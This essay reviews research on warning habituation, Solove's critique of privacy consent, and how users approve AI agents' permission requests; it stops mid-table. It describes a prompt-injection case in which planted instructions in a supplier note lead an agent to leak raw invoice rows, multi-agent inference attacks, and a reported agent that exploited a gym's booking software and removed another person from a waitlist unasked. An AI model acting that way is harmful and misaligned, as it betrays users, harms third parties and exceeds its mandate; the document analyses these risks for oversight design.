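In the first experiment, people who thought they were reviewing online games reached a site that seemed to need a Microsoft browser plug-in. Some of them saw an installation dialog that named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". The second experiment replaced the plug-in with a game that requested access to all the files on the computer. The best attractors cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half, though the second experiment gave weaker evidence because it had fewer participants.

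Each person saw only one such dialog, so these two experiments measured habits people already had. A third experiment created the habit first. Participants dismissed the same dialog many times while one of its fields contained nothing useful, and then that field changed to show the information they needed to answer correctly. According to the review of earlier research in Vance and colleagues' *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, only 14% of users noticed the change immediately. People who saw the attractors that blocked the button were two to three times as likely to notice it as those who saw an ordinary dialog. The same review describes a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), which varied how often the dialog appeared. More frequent exposure cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change to a third.

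These experiments are strong evidence that frequent requests make people miss things. But they don't fully separate habituation from a reasonable decision to stop reading a field that has been useless thirty times. The attractors also take time. Four seconds is a short wait for one installation, but a user who has to wait four seconds for each of a hundred requests may look for a way to turn them off.

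### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

*So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft, is the best-known defence of people who ignore security advice. Following the advice takes effort every day, while the attacks it prevents are rare and often do little damage. Herley calculated that if American internet users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for fraud, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from phishing (the use of fake websites and messages to steal passwords). On this view, people reject the advice because following it isn't worth the effort, and they may be paying full attention when they do.

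The same reasoning applies to a single request. Checking it is worthwhile if the chance that it is harmful, multiplied by the loss from approving a harmful one, exceeds the cost of checking. (This assumes that a check always finds the problem; checking is worth less if it doesn't.) Suppose a check takes ten seconds and the user values her time at $18 an hour, so a check costs five cents. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and approving it would cost her $100, checking saves her one cent on average, and she is right not to bother. If one in 1,000 is harmful, checking saves her ten cents on average, and she should check.

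The argument is weaker when a single mistake can do great damage. If an agent could delete the only copy of a year's work, checking every deletion may be sensible even if nearly all of them are harmless. The argument also assumes that the user knows roughly how often requests go wrong, but someone who never checks may not find out until she suffers a loss.

If people are weighing warnings in this way, even crudely, they should heed the ones that are usually right. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what users of the Chrome and Firefox browsers did with 25.4 million security warnings during ordinary browsing. They measured how often people clicked through a warning and went on to the website:

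| What the browser warned about | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| A site that spreads malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| A phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A site whose identity it could not verify | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people turned back. This is good evidence that users don't click through every warning they see. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, but in one of them 46% of participants said they had gone ahead because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

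The pattern also broadly fits the idea that people had good reason to dismiss warnings. In both browsers, they ignored identity warnings more often than warnings about malicious software and phishing, which were almost always correct. Identity warnings were often wrong because browsers could rarely distinguish an attacker from a badly configured server. An earlier study had found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered a false identity warning.

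The 37-point gap between the two browsers' identity warnings needs another explanation. Akhawe and Felt doubt that it has much to do with Firefox's warning taking three clicks to pass and Chrome's only one, because 84% of people who made the first two clicks in Firefox also made the third. Part of the gap may exist because Chrome didn't let anyone bypass the warning on certain important sites, including PayPal, so its figure leaves out cases where people might have been most careful. The researchers estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

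By default, Firefox also remembered when a user had chosen to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times. She clicks through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome, although the sites are the same. A high approval rate for an agent's requests could be misleading in the same way if the agent keeps asking about something the user has already decided. Asking again may also do harm, since Chrome users who saw more warnings may have paid less attention to each.

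Akhawe and Felt thought appearance contributed to the gap but was probably not its main cause. It may have mattered more than they expected. After Google redesigned Chrome's identity warning to visually favour the safe choice, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

The browser records also contain some evidence of wear. Chrome's most common identity error was a certificate from an issuer that the browser didn't trust. It accounted for 56% of these warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, which were much rarer. They also clicked through the common error faster, with about half of the click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. This is consistent with warning fatigue, as Akhawe and Felt note, but it doesn't show whether people had stopped seeing the common warning or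 had learned that it was usually a false alarm. An expired certificate may also have surprised people because the site had worked before.

### Is it tiredness?

Researchers often use "fatigue" and "habituation" interchangeably. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance and colleagues object to this and name Akhawe and Felt's paper as an example. A tired person should respond poorly even to something completely new, so the researchers showed some of the Batman sorters a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security dialog. People who saw the duck after the fifteenth picture responded to it no differently from those who saw it after the first. Tiredness therefore doesn't explain why people in that experiment became careless. But the task lasted about five minutes, which would hardly tire anyone, so this result doesn't rule out tiredness in someone who has supervised an agent for hours.

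Electronic health records show doctors alerts about drug interactions and reminders about overdue tests, and doctors ignore many of them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined several years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. Accepting an alert in this setting means following its advice, so the concern is that doctors accept too few, whereas with an AI agent's requests the concern is that users approve them too readily.

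Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during the same patient visit. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were ones the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Workload, measured by the number of patients and visits, made no clear difference, although it should have if simple tiredness were the cause.

Simple habituation doesn't explain the clinic results well either. Acceptance of a new reminder did not decline over time in the clinics, although it did among the students in the app store. The clinicians may already have been habituated to the general look of the reminders and so paid little attention to a new one from the start. A simpler explanation is that they had little to learn from a reminder they had already considered for the same patient. Ignoring it would then be reasonable, and the remedy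 would be to stop repeating it. However, the data are observational. A patient who triggers six reminders is probably sicker than one who triggers a single reminder, so the doctor may have more urgent things to do during the visit.

### Is it resignation?

Resignation is the hardest of the five to detect from clicks, because a resigned person may pay full attention. None of the warning experiments measured it, and most were badly suited to doing so because participants lost little by refusing. For example, a student who turned down one app in Vance and colleagues' store could choose another.

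Böhme and Köpsell's experiment comes closest to testing whether some people agree only because they think they must. If they do, telling people that the decision is voluntary should lower the consent rate, and it did. But the rate would also fall under the researchers' own explanation, that the wording broke a habit. Telling the two explanations apart would require asking people whether they had understood the request and whether they thought they could refuse.

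If an agent responds to a refusal by looking for another way to finish the errand, the user has a real choice each time it asks. If it simply stops, or asks for the same thing again a minute later, she may soon conclude that refusing is pointless, however carefully she reads the requests.

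## Why does Solove say that even informed people cannot manage their own privacy?

Solove says that even informed people cannot manage their own privacy because too many organisations hold their data, and because the harm from revealing one fact depends on what somebody later combines it with. Nobody can know what that will be when they consent, so more knowledge and more care would not solve most of the problem.

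Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, made this argument in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He uses "privacy self-management" to mean a legal regime that gives people rights to notice, access and consent, then leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of every use of their data. Under this regime, lawmakers can stay neutral about whether a use is good or bad, and a person's consent makes almost any use legitimate.

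Solove noticed that reformers kept responding to the failures of privacy self-management by proposing more of it. In 2012 the FTC and the White House each published a new privacy framework because they were dissatisfied with the existing approach, but both still centred on giving consumers clearer choices.

### Uninformed people and skewed decisions

Solove divides the obstacles into cognitive problems, which come from how people make decisions, and structural problems, which come from how the law sets up those decisions.

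The simplest cognitive problem is that people don't know what they are agreeing to. Few read privacy notices, and many have false beliefs about what companies may do with their data. In one survey Solove cites, 75% of respondents thought a website with a privacy policy could not share their information with other companies, and 64% did not know that a supermarket may sell records of what they buy.

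Someone who reads and understands a notice may still lack the expertise to judge the possible consequences. Even if she has that expertise, the way a company presents the choice can skew her decision. People tend to see familiar dangers as greater than unfamiliar ones, and they share more personal information when they feel in control, whether or not they are. Giving people more settings to protect their privacy may therefore make them feel safer than they are. Solove compares these obstacles to the doorkeepers in Franz Kafka's "Before the Law", each more powerful than the last.

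Education and honest design might reduce all of these problems. In the more original part of the article, Solove assumes they have succeeded completely, so that everybody is rational, fully informed and unbiased.

### Too many organisations

Even this ideal person would run out of time. Solove cites McDonald and Cranor's estimate of what it would cost to read every policy, and adds that many organisations change their policies often. He compares this person to a student whose five or six teachers each set a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening, which adds up to more than the student can finish. Similarly, a company's short, honest notice may take only a minute to read, but people still don't have time to read one from every company.

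More time would not be enough either. Many of the organisations that hold her data never deal with her directly, and she can't refuse a data broker she has never heard of.

### Harmless facts that add up

Solove uses the term "aggregation effect" for what happens when someone combines small pieces of data. A person reveals one harmless fact and later another, and somebody combines them to infer a third that she would have kept to herself. With only two facts, she might anticipate this. But Solove imagines a person who reveals 50,000 facts over ten years without harm. The next fact is just as innocuous, but a newly invented algorithm combines it with facts she disclosed years earlier and infers something damaging. She could not have anticipated the algorithm when she made those disclosures, because it did not exist.

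Wang (2024) notes in *Network Harms* that millions of people may share a birthday, but far fewer also have a dog, a red car and two children. Each added detail shrinks the group, until it may contain only one person. The law often treats data as safe once a company has removed the names, but Wang argues that methods for linking data back to people have made this protection largely useless. Solove gives the example of supposedly anonymous search records from the internet company AOL, which a reporter used to identify one of the people searching.

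Combining data can also expose a secret about someone whose name is already known. Suppose a woman gave up drinking last year and has told only her family. Since then she has agreed to three uses of her data:

| What she agrees to | What she gets | What the record shows | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map app stores her location | Directions | Two evenings a week at a church hall | Choir practice |
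| A supermarket records her purchases | Discounts | She no longer buys wine | A diet |
| A bookshop keeps her order history | Recommendations | A memoir by a former drinker | Everybody is reading it |

Each company has told her, briefly and accurately, that it shares data with partners. She reads this, thinks that plenty of people go to church halls, and accepts. All three decisions are sensible.

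A data broker then buys the three records and matches them by her email address. Suppose that one adult in 50 is recovering from a drinking problem, and that each of the three facts is ten times as common among those adults as among everyone else. The odds that she is in recovery start at 1 to 49, and each fact multiplies them by ten. One fact raises the probability from 2% to about 17%, two raise it to 67%, and all three raise it to 95%. The broker sells the conclusion that she is in recovery to a firm that screens job applicants. If anyone had asked her whether recruiters could know about her drinking, she would have refused.

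The calculation assumes that the three facts are otherwise unrelated. Real clues seldom are, so a careful analyst would be less certain. If someone sold the conclusion anyway, a woman who sings in the choir and is on a diet could lose a job over a drinking problem she never had.

Brookings' *Databuse Digital Privacy and the Mosaic* raises a reasonable objection to this kind of example, which is that people hand over such data knowingly, often for some benefit and often on the understanding that somebody will combine it and mine it. The woman in the example did get directions and discounts, and she knew that companies might combine her data. But she had no idea what they would find, so it is less reasonable to hold her to her choice than to hold a gambler to a bet when she knew roughly what the odds were.

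### Harm that comes later

Agreeing to a use of data usually brings an immediate benefit, while the harm may come years later and from a different organisation. When the harm depends on how the data is later combined with other data, the person agreeing can't estimate how likely or how large it is, so she can't tell whether a request is worth checking.

Many of the harms are also small. Solove compares them to bee stings, because one does little damage but thousands can kill, and to pollution, because many unconnected organisations each contribute a little over a long period. Citron and Solove (2022) describe the usual effects as frustration, anxiety and inconvenience, spread across many people. American courts struggle with such harms and have dismissed many privacy claims because they found no harm that the law recognises. So a person who agreed too readily can't count on a court to remedy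 the harm afterwards.

Her decision affects other people too. The broker could learn what the three facts suggest only from the records of people whose drinking history it already knew, so their disclosures helped to expose her. Solove adds that society benefits both from privacy, which gives people room to read and think freely, and from analysing personal data, which has led to better medical treatments. Someone weighing only her own gains and losses has no reason to count either benefit.

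### Why better notices would not cure it

To warn the woman properly, the map company would have to tell her what the supermarket and the bookshop know about her, who will buy all three records, and what methods the buyer will use. The company doesn't know any of this, so it can't tell her, however clearly it writes.

It could at least warn her that such things happen. Privacy Patterns' *Increasing awareness of information aggregation*, which advises software designers, suggests showing users a hypothetical example of a company combining dull facts into a surprising one. This would probably teach people something, but the same warning applies to every app and shop the woman uses. It gives her no particular reason to refuse the map app, and she could act on it only by refusing nearly everything.

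Solove sees a further conflict between making a notice simple and making it informative, because the consequences of sharing data are complicated and a short notice will leave out most of what matters. He is also doubtful about Calo's "visceral notice", which would make people feel a risk instead of reading about it. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets may work because cancer and death are terrible and concrete, but it's hard to think of a picture that would make people feel the risk of what a data broker might infer about them.

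He still considers clearer notices worth having, since they help with the cognitive problems.

### The consent dilemma

Solove also resists having lawmakers take the decision away from people, even though their consent means so little. The dilemma in his title is that accepting weak consent lets a company do almost anything it can get people to click on, while overriding consent protects people by removing choices that some of them value.

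Solove imagines a woman with bulimia who wants to write publicly about her illness. An employer might read her writing and turn her down for a job. But she finds the writing cathartic, it may help other people with the illness, and it might even start her career as an author and campaigner. A law that stopped her "for her own good" would restrict her freedom to protect it. Other people like personalised advertising, or are happy for it to pay for websites they use for free. He sees no reason to call them foolish, because it isn't clear that they lose by it. The law also lets adults smoke, play football and work in coal mines, which are more obviously dangerous than joining a loyalty scheme.

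Solove came to think that stricter consent rules would fail. He had once been optimistic about "opt-in" rules, under which a company may not use data until the person actively agrees, but a company can make agreement a condition of the service. Apple's iTunes terms filled more than fifty screens on an iPhone, and customers who wanted to download apps had to accept them. Opt-in could also make matters worse, because a company with a clear "yes" on record may feel entitled to do more with the data than one that relies on its customers' silence. The company may also describe future uses as vaguely as possible to avoid having to ask again.

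The GDPR, which came three years after Solove's article, deals with part of this through its rule against tied consent. That rule is an improvement on the iTunes screens, but it doesn't address the aggregation problem, since people can freely consent to each of several uses and still object to the combined result.

### What Solove proposed in 2013

Solove wanted to keep self-management but expect much less of it. He asked lawmakers to develop a coherent account of valid consent that reflects what psychologists have learned about how people make decisions. (In 2024 he proposed one himself, called "murky consent".) Until they had one, he thought the law could make some use of "nudges", which present choices in ways that steer people without removing any option.

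Solove also thought people should manage their privacy only selectively. Someone may care a lot about who sees her profile on one social network and not at all about the settings of a shopping site. She should be free to adjust her settings on the social network and rely on basic protection on the shopping site, just as she buys milk without being an expert on dairy hygiene.

More ambitiously, Solove wanted the law to focus on what organisations do with data after collecting it. An agency might examine new uses when companies propose them. It could forbid some, limit others, require fresh consent for a few and allow the rest. In the case of the woman in recovery, the agency would review a specific plan to sell recruiters guesses about applicants' drinking, which is far easier to judge than a map app's request for location. Solove admits that lawmakers can't foresee future uses much better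 than individuals can, so his proposal lets them decide later, when they have less to predict.

Finally, he wanted lawmakers to stop being neutral about how data is used and write basic rules on which uses are acceptable. His model was the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of American rules for business transactions that the parties can often change by agreement. He would have banned a use outright only in extreme cases.

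Solove offered these as directions for reform and did not claim to have a complete solution. But he insisted that notices should stay, partly because a company must find out what it does with people's data before it can write one. He suggested that this may have been the greatest practical effect of self-management. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, similarly argued that disclosures are valuable even if consent frameworks are not.

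### Do people show by their conduct that they don't care?

Some commentators argue that people put a low value on their privacy, and that governments should therefore regulate it less. They treat what people do as better evidence than what people say. In an experiment by Alastair Beresford and colleagues, participants bought a DVD from one of two stores. One charged a euro less but asked for their date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for their year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper store, although 95% had said that they were interested in protecting their personal information. Researchers call this gap between words and conduct the "privacy paradox".

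In 2013 Solove attributed the gap to biases and other obstacles to rational choice. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2020), he denies that there is a paradox. People who tell a survey that they value privacy are expressing a general attitude, while people buying a DVD are judging one risk in one setting. The two can differ without contradiction, much as someone who values her health can still eat a slice of cake. A customer who tells a store her income also doesn't give up all her privacy, since she may still expect the store to keep the figure secure and not publish it.

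This is a good reply to the DVD experiment, which shows at most how much people would pay to keep a few facts from one store. The aggregation problem strengthens this reply, because the buyers couldn't know what those facts might later reveal. Another study that Solove discusses is harder to answer. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked people about Gmail's automated scanning of their messages, and the average rating for intrusiveness was 7.63 out of 10. Yet only about 35% were willing to pay anything for a service that didn't scan, and the median amount among those was $15 a year. The question was about a specific practice, so the difference between general attitudes and specific risks doesn't explain much of this result. Some respondents may have thought that paying was pointless while their friends' email providers went on scanning. But the natural reading is that many people dislike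 the practice only mildly, and a regulator should consider this before treating every survey complaint as a reason for a new law.

Solove's other reply concerns people who never change a setting or opt out of anything. Solove argues that managing one's privacy is endless and can't work across thousands of organisations, so "resignation is a rational response to the impossibility of privacy self-management". On this view, doing nothing is poor evidence of indifference, because someone who cared deeply might also do nothing. I find this persuasive, but it also means that conduct can't show that people value privacy highly. The case for regulation then has to rest, as Solove's does, on the harms themselves and on what privacy does for society.

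### Could better tools make self-management feasible?

Critics can accept Solove's account of the burden on individuals and still prefer a market solution. In a comment on Schneier's *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent* (2013), a blog post about Solove's article, Julien Couvreur argued that people needn't manage their privacy alone. He suggested that reviewers could summarise contracts, browsers could warn about trackers, and people could delegate most decisions in bulk to an organisation they trust, as users of ad blockers already do when they choose someone else's blocklist.

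This is a strong answer to the problem of scale, because one decision about whom to trust can replace thousands of decisions about websites. In 2013 Solove considered a similar idea, letting people set their preferences once for all organisations. He doubted that one set of choices would suit every case, since the consequences of sharing data depend on who receives it. Couvreur's version handles this better, because an expert who maintains a list can treat each company differently.

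Software does much less to address aggregation. Blocking software can stop a tracker from collecting data in the browser, but it can't detect what a supermarket sells to a broker. To warn the woman in recovery, a tool would need a record of everything she had already disclosed and everything buyers could infer from it, so it would hold the profile she wanted nobody to have. Even then, it could not reliably predict what future algorithms might infer.

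New legal rights can run into the same difficulty. California's 2018 privacy law lets people find out what data a company holds about them and opt out of its sale, but Solove complains that such rights give people more to do. In 2020 he therefore recommended regulating the "architecture" of the data economy, meaning how organisations use, keep and transfer data, so that protection would not depend on what each person remembers to do.

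### Is the alternative paternalism?

One objection to that recommendation is that lawmakers would be deciding what is good for people. Bambauer, in *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, objects that privacy law already treats data as something people own, and departs from that approach only to make it harder for them to sell or give away their data. Solove shares much of this worry, as his example of the woman with bulimia shows.

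The worry is much more serious for some rules than for others. Stopping that woman from publishing her story would silence her. Stopping a recruiter from buying a guess about an applicant's drinking restricts the recruiter and the broker, and takes from the applicant only an option that hardly anyone would want. Most of Solove's proposals are of the second kind, so the charge of paternalism seems to me weak against them. It is stronger against, say, a ban on personalised advertising, because some people like such advertising and it pays for things they use.

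Couvreur raises a different problem, which Solove's proposals don't fully answer. The people who misjudge their own privacy also vote, and they may vote for bad privacy laws. Those laws would bind even people who chose carefully, while a bad personal choice does most of its harm to the person who made it. Regulators are less likely to make mistakes if they wait until a company proposes a particular use of data, but they will still make some.

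Solove's attempt to avoid paternalism by writing rules that people can waive also has a weakness, because a waiver is a form of consent. He suggests that lawmakers could make some rules harder to waive than others, but he doesn't say how hard. If waiving a rule takes only a click, a company that can get every customer to accept fifty screens of terms can get the waiver too.

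## How closely do AI agents' permission requests resemble privacy consent?

AI agents' permission requests resemble privacy consent in that users can face too many to consider carefully, and approvals that look harmless one by one can add up to something they would have refused. But a single request is usually much easier to judge than a privacy notice, because it concerns one action in a task the user chose.

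| Feature | Privacy notice | Agent's permission request | Is the agent's user better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she approves | Every practice in a long document | Usually one action, such as a payment | Yes |
| What she already knows | Little about how companies use data | What she asked the agent to do | Yes |
| When the effects appear | Often years later | Often within minutes, but not when data leaks | Sometimes |
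| Who is asking | An organisation that wants her data | Software that is meant to work for her | Usually |
| How often it comes | About once per organisation | Up to dozens of times per task | No |
| When it comes | Before she uses the service | During the task, while she may be doing something else | No |
| Who words it | The organisation, identically for everyone | The product's software, or the model itself, afresh each time | Not if the model words it |
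| Where her data may go | The organisation and its partners | The agent, its maker and any further agents | No |

### Do Solove's three problems carry over?

Solove's structural problems were scale, aggregation and the difficulty of assessing harm in advance.

AI agents' permission requests can also become too numerous to review, though they come from one product instead of thousands of organisations. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, write that a single programming task can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command or call to another service. Suppose a programmer gives an agent five such tasks a day, and each needs 40 approvals. At ten seconds per approval, checking them would take about 33 minutes a day, close to the 40 minutes that McDonald and Cranor estimated for reading every privacy policy. The burden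 is easier to reduce with agents because the company that makes the agent decides when it asks, whereas no single company could have shortened every website's privacy policy.

Harm is easier to assess for some agent actions than for privacy consent, but just as hard for others. Someone who approves a €212 payment knows what she will lose if it is a mistake, while someone who lets an agent share her data has no such figure. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, give the example of a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries. A scammer could use the schedule to infer when the house is empty, even though delivery times hardly look sensitive.

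Aggregation carries over intact. An agent can combine steps that the user would approve separately into a result she has forbidden.

### The invoice case

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The task then goes wrong in four steps:

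1. The agent opens the invoices, which it has to do to add them up.
2. It reads a note from a supplier that contains planted instructions, and follows them. (This kind of attack is called prompt injection.)
3. It copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. It asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The last request looks harmless. The agent is allowed to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. A user who reads every word and remembers her instruction would still have good reason to click "Allow". The request breaks her instruction only because of what the agent put in the file earlier, which the screen doesn't show.

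Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, one that a reviewer can recognise only by relating the request to earlier events. A local violation is visible in the request itself, as it would be if the agent asked to send the file to a stranger. The user could catch the cumulative violation by opening report.csv, but if she has to inspect every attachment, she is doing much of the work she delegated. A full log of the agent's steps would contain the missing fact, but she would have to find it and connect it to the request. (Hossain and colleagues built and tested an approval screen that makes the connection for her.)

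Like the woman in recovery whose records the data broker combined, the user makes sensible decisions that add up to a bad result. Nobody could have given that woman a specific warning when she agreed, but in the invoice case everything needed for a warning exists before the user clicks: her instruction, the raw rows, and the fact that the agent copied them. Aggregation within one agent's task is therefore easier to address than the problem Solove described, if the software keeps a reliable record. Once the file has left, the user faces Solove's problem again.

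Permissions can add up in the same way without an attacker. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes an agent that is allowed to read a company's customer records and write to its marketing platform. Somebody authorised each permission, but when the agent moves customers' data from one system to the other, it uses the data in a new way that nobody explicitly agreed to.

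### Why one request is easier to judge

A user who has asked an agent to book a flight to Lisbon can tell that a request to open her medical records is out of place, even if she knows little about privacy. With a privacy notice, she has no such specific task to judge the request against, because companies tend to define the purpose of their data collection broadly, for example as "improving services". Kochar and colleagues argue that the user's task could set a much tighter limit on what an agent may collect. They admit that the limit can be hard to draw when she states the task in ordinary language, since "Plan my trip" might or might not include reading her email.

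Quick effects should also help people learn. A user who carelessly approves the wrong flight finds out when the confirmation arrives and may check the next booking properly. But she learns only from mistakes she can see. After she approves the invoice file, the task seems to have gone well, so she may conclude that such requests are safe.

An agent is also supposed to work for the person it asks, whereas a website usually gains when she agrees. Answering an agent's question carefully may get her a better result, but reading a website's privacy notice carefully doesn't improve the service she gets. Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success at tasks by up to 74%. Clarifying questions are not quite requests for permission, but a user who finds an agent's questions useful has some reason to read them.

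The company behind the agent has interests of its own. Kochar and colleagues built a demonstration travel-booking platform with six actions. The platform itself started two of them, tracking fares and signing the user up for a newsletter. Under its default settings, four of the six went ahead without the user's approval. The researchers wrote the software to mirror common practice, so it illustrates the conflict of interest but doesn't measure how widespread it is.

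### What makes agents' requests harder

People hand a task to an agent partly so they can do other work, which its requests then interrupt. Wang and colleagues say that users become "OK-button machines". Clicking "Allow" barely disturbs their concentration, but checking a request properly may. For a user who values her time at $18 an hour, a ten-second check costs five cents. If a harmful approval would cost her $100, checking is worthwhile when more than one request in 2,000 is harmful. If she then needs a minute to get back into her own work, the check costs 35 cents, and the threshold rises to about one in 290. The interruption may therefore make it reasonable for her to stop checking, even though the agent is no safer.

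A user can't settle everything at the start, because an agent chooses its actions as the task unfolds. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table, and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has her address, though she has no reservation there. When she asked the agent to book a table, she probably didn't consider that failed attempts would share her address too. The agent could ask before each attempt, but Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking about every decision would produce the same habituation as cookie banners.

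Another weakness is that a model may word each request differently, in text only one user ever sees. A privacy notice may be slanted, but everyone gets the same text, so a journalist or regulator can examine it. If planted instructions have already misled the agent, its description of an action may also be misleading. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues' system records the tool calls the agent actually makes and ignores the agent's description of them. Products that display the tool call itself avoid some of this danger, but what they show users is more technical.

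An agent that words its own requests can also steer the answer. Jenkins and colleagues imagine an agent that urges someone to stand up. If her vital signs suggest a health risk, the agent is helping her, but if the main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules, the same words may be manipulative. Timing can also influence the answer, even by accident. An agent that makes its one risky request after a run of trivial ones may get the same careless approval as the location request in Vance and colleagues' Batman experiment.

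### Several agents, and people who never agreed

When one agent passes work to another, it also has to pass on the user's decision. Jenkins and colleagues warn that if the user withdraws her consent halfway through a task, another agent may carry on as though it still applied, and companies further along may already have stored her data. ITPro adds that an agent's access credentials can stay valid for hours after somebody revokes its permission. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) warns that agents working at different times could gain more privileges unnoticed if no one brings the user's separate approvals together.

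Data from several agents can also be combined to reveal something that no single agent disclosed. Suppose one agent reveals that the five members of a team earn €300,000 in total, and another reveals that the four longest-serving members earn €245,000. Subtracting one figure from the other shows that the newest member earns €55,000. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) sets up the same kind of problem with language models. One agent might hold a table that matches customer numbers to names, and another a table that matches the numbers to products. A hostile agent can question both and work out who bought what. The researchers constructed the tables for the experiment, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

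*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically for agents that work in a chain. It limits how much each agent's output may reveal about the sensitive information that agent holds. It then shows that the chain as a whole can reveal significantly more, even when every agent respects its limit. A user who approves each agent's access separately could therefore underestimate how much the chain reveals, even after judging each agent correctly.

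Checking only the final output is no better. *AgentSCOPE* (2026) tested seven models and found that the vast majority of inappropriate data flows occurred at intermediate steps, where such a check can't detect them. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a research survey, describes disclosure through combined information as the privacy problem most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least.

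An agent may also affect people who never see its permission requests. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* reports that an Australian man asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. By his account, it exploited flaws in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened, and removed a person ahead of him from the list. The man had not authorised it to get him a place by any means necessary.

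Suppose the agent had asked, "Shall I remove the person ahead of you?" and he had agreed. He would have understood the request, but his consent would still have been invalid because the place on the list wasn't his to give away. A patient can permit surgery on her own body but not on someone else's. A better permission prompt might discourage a decent user from harming others, but it can't make the harm legitimate. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that agents acting for several people will need some form of group consent, though this wouldn't help a stranger on a waiting list.

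### How much of this have researchers measured?

Researchers who compare agents' requests with privacy consent mostly offer arguments. Kochar and colleagues claim that the shortcomings of notice-and-choice are "even more acute" with agents, because agents handle so much sensitive data and may pass it to companies the user doesn't know about. They reviewed the published documentation of 30 AI products and found, for example, that only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default. This is a good reason to doubt that users know what they have agreed to, but it doesn't show how users respond to a prompt. Jenkins and colleagues report the conclusions of a three-day workshop with 30 experts. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* compares repeated approvals to cookie banners and says that errors can rise by up to 50%, a figure it takes from other research.

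Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems built by companies and found that 15 ask users to approve actions while the agent is running. They treat this widespread use as evidence that human participation is more reliable than the automated alternatives. This argument is weak because, by the same reasoning, the spread of privacy policies would show that people read them. Wang and colleagues also say that people click through more than 90% of browsers' identity warnings without reading them, but in Akhawe and Felt's records, the click-through rate was well below that in both browsers.

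Hossain and colleagues did test people's decisions, but half of the requests in their study were unsafe. They think habituation becomes the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, and cite the older studies of consent dialogs and browser warnings. That is a sensible inference from those studies, but Hossain and colleagues' experiment didn't test it.

### What the comparison predicts

If agents' requests wear people down as security warnings do, users should catch a smaller share of unsafe requests as the number of prompts rises. A good experiment would vary the number of prompts while keeping the share of unsafe ones constant, say at 5%. Otherwise, people who see more prompts might check less because a smaller share of the prompts are dangerous. It would also have to measure the catch rate directly. If users approve every harmless request, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40% would raise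 the approval rate only from 96% to 98%, which would be easy to miss.

Informative requests should help users more than bare ones, especially with cumulative violations. In the invoice case, a line saying that report.csv contains raw invoice rows would give the user the fact she needs. An explanation should help less with a local violation, such as a payment to a stranger, because the problem is already on the screen. The benefit should also shrink over a long session if people stop reading the requests.

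The rate at which users catch unsafe requests should fall less for mistakes they soon notice, such as a wrong booking, than for leaks they may never discover. If the rate stayed the same for both kinds over hundreds of prompts, privacy notices would be a poor guide to how people supervise agents.

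## Do people approve AI agents' requests without checking them?

Many people do, at least when a coding agent asks them often. In the largest experiment so far, run by a company with a product to promote, paid testers approved about six out of seven clearly dangerous commands. Smaller studies have found that people catch around half of unsafe requests or more. It is fairly certain that people miss many unsafe requests, but the share they miss is still quite unclear.

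The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The agent works on a programmer's computer, and by default it used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%, which the company took as a sign that many users were clicking reflexively.

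Users said no much more often when Claude Code showed them a plan before starting work, rejecting 39% of plans. *SWE-chat* (2026) offers some outside support. It analysed nearly two million tool calls by coding agents and found that users often interrupt just as the agent moves from planning to doing.

So these people don't agree to everything. But a programmer may reject a perfectly safe plan because she would rather do the job another way, while she is unlikely to have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder. The gap between 39% and 3% shows that people have more preferences about plans. It may also show that they read plans more closely, but the two figures alone can't separate these explanations.

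### Why 97% could describe anyone

Users with the same approval rate can have very different catch rates, and the approval rate reveals even less when danger is rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. Two users each refuse 30 of them:

| User | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
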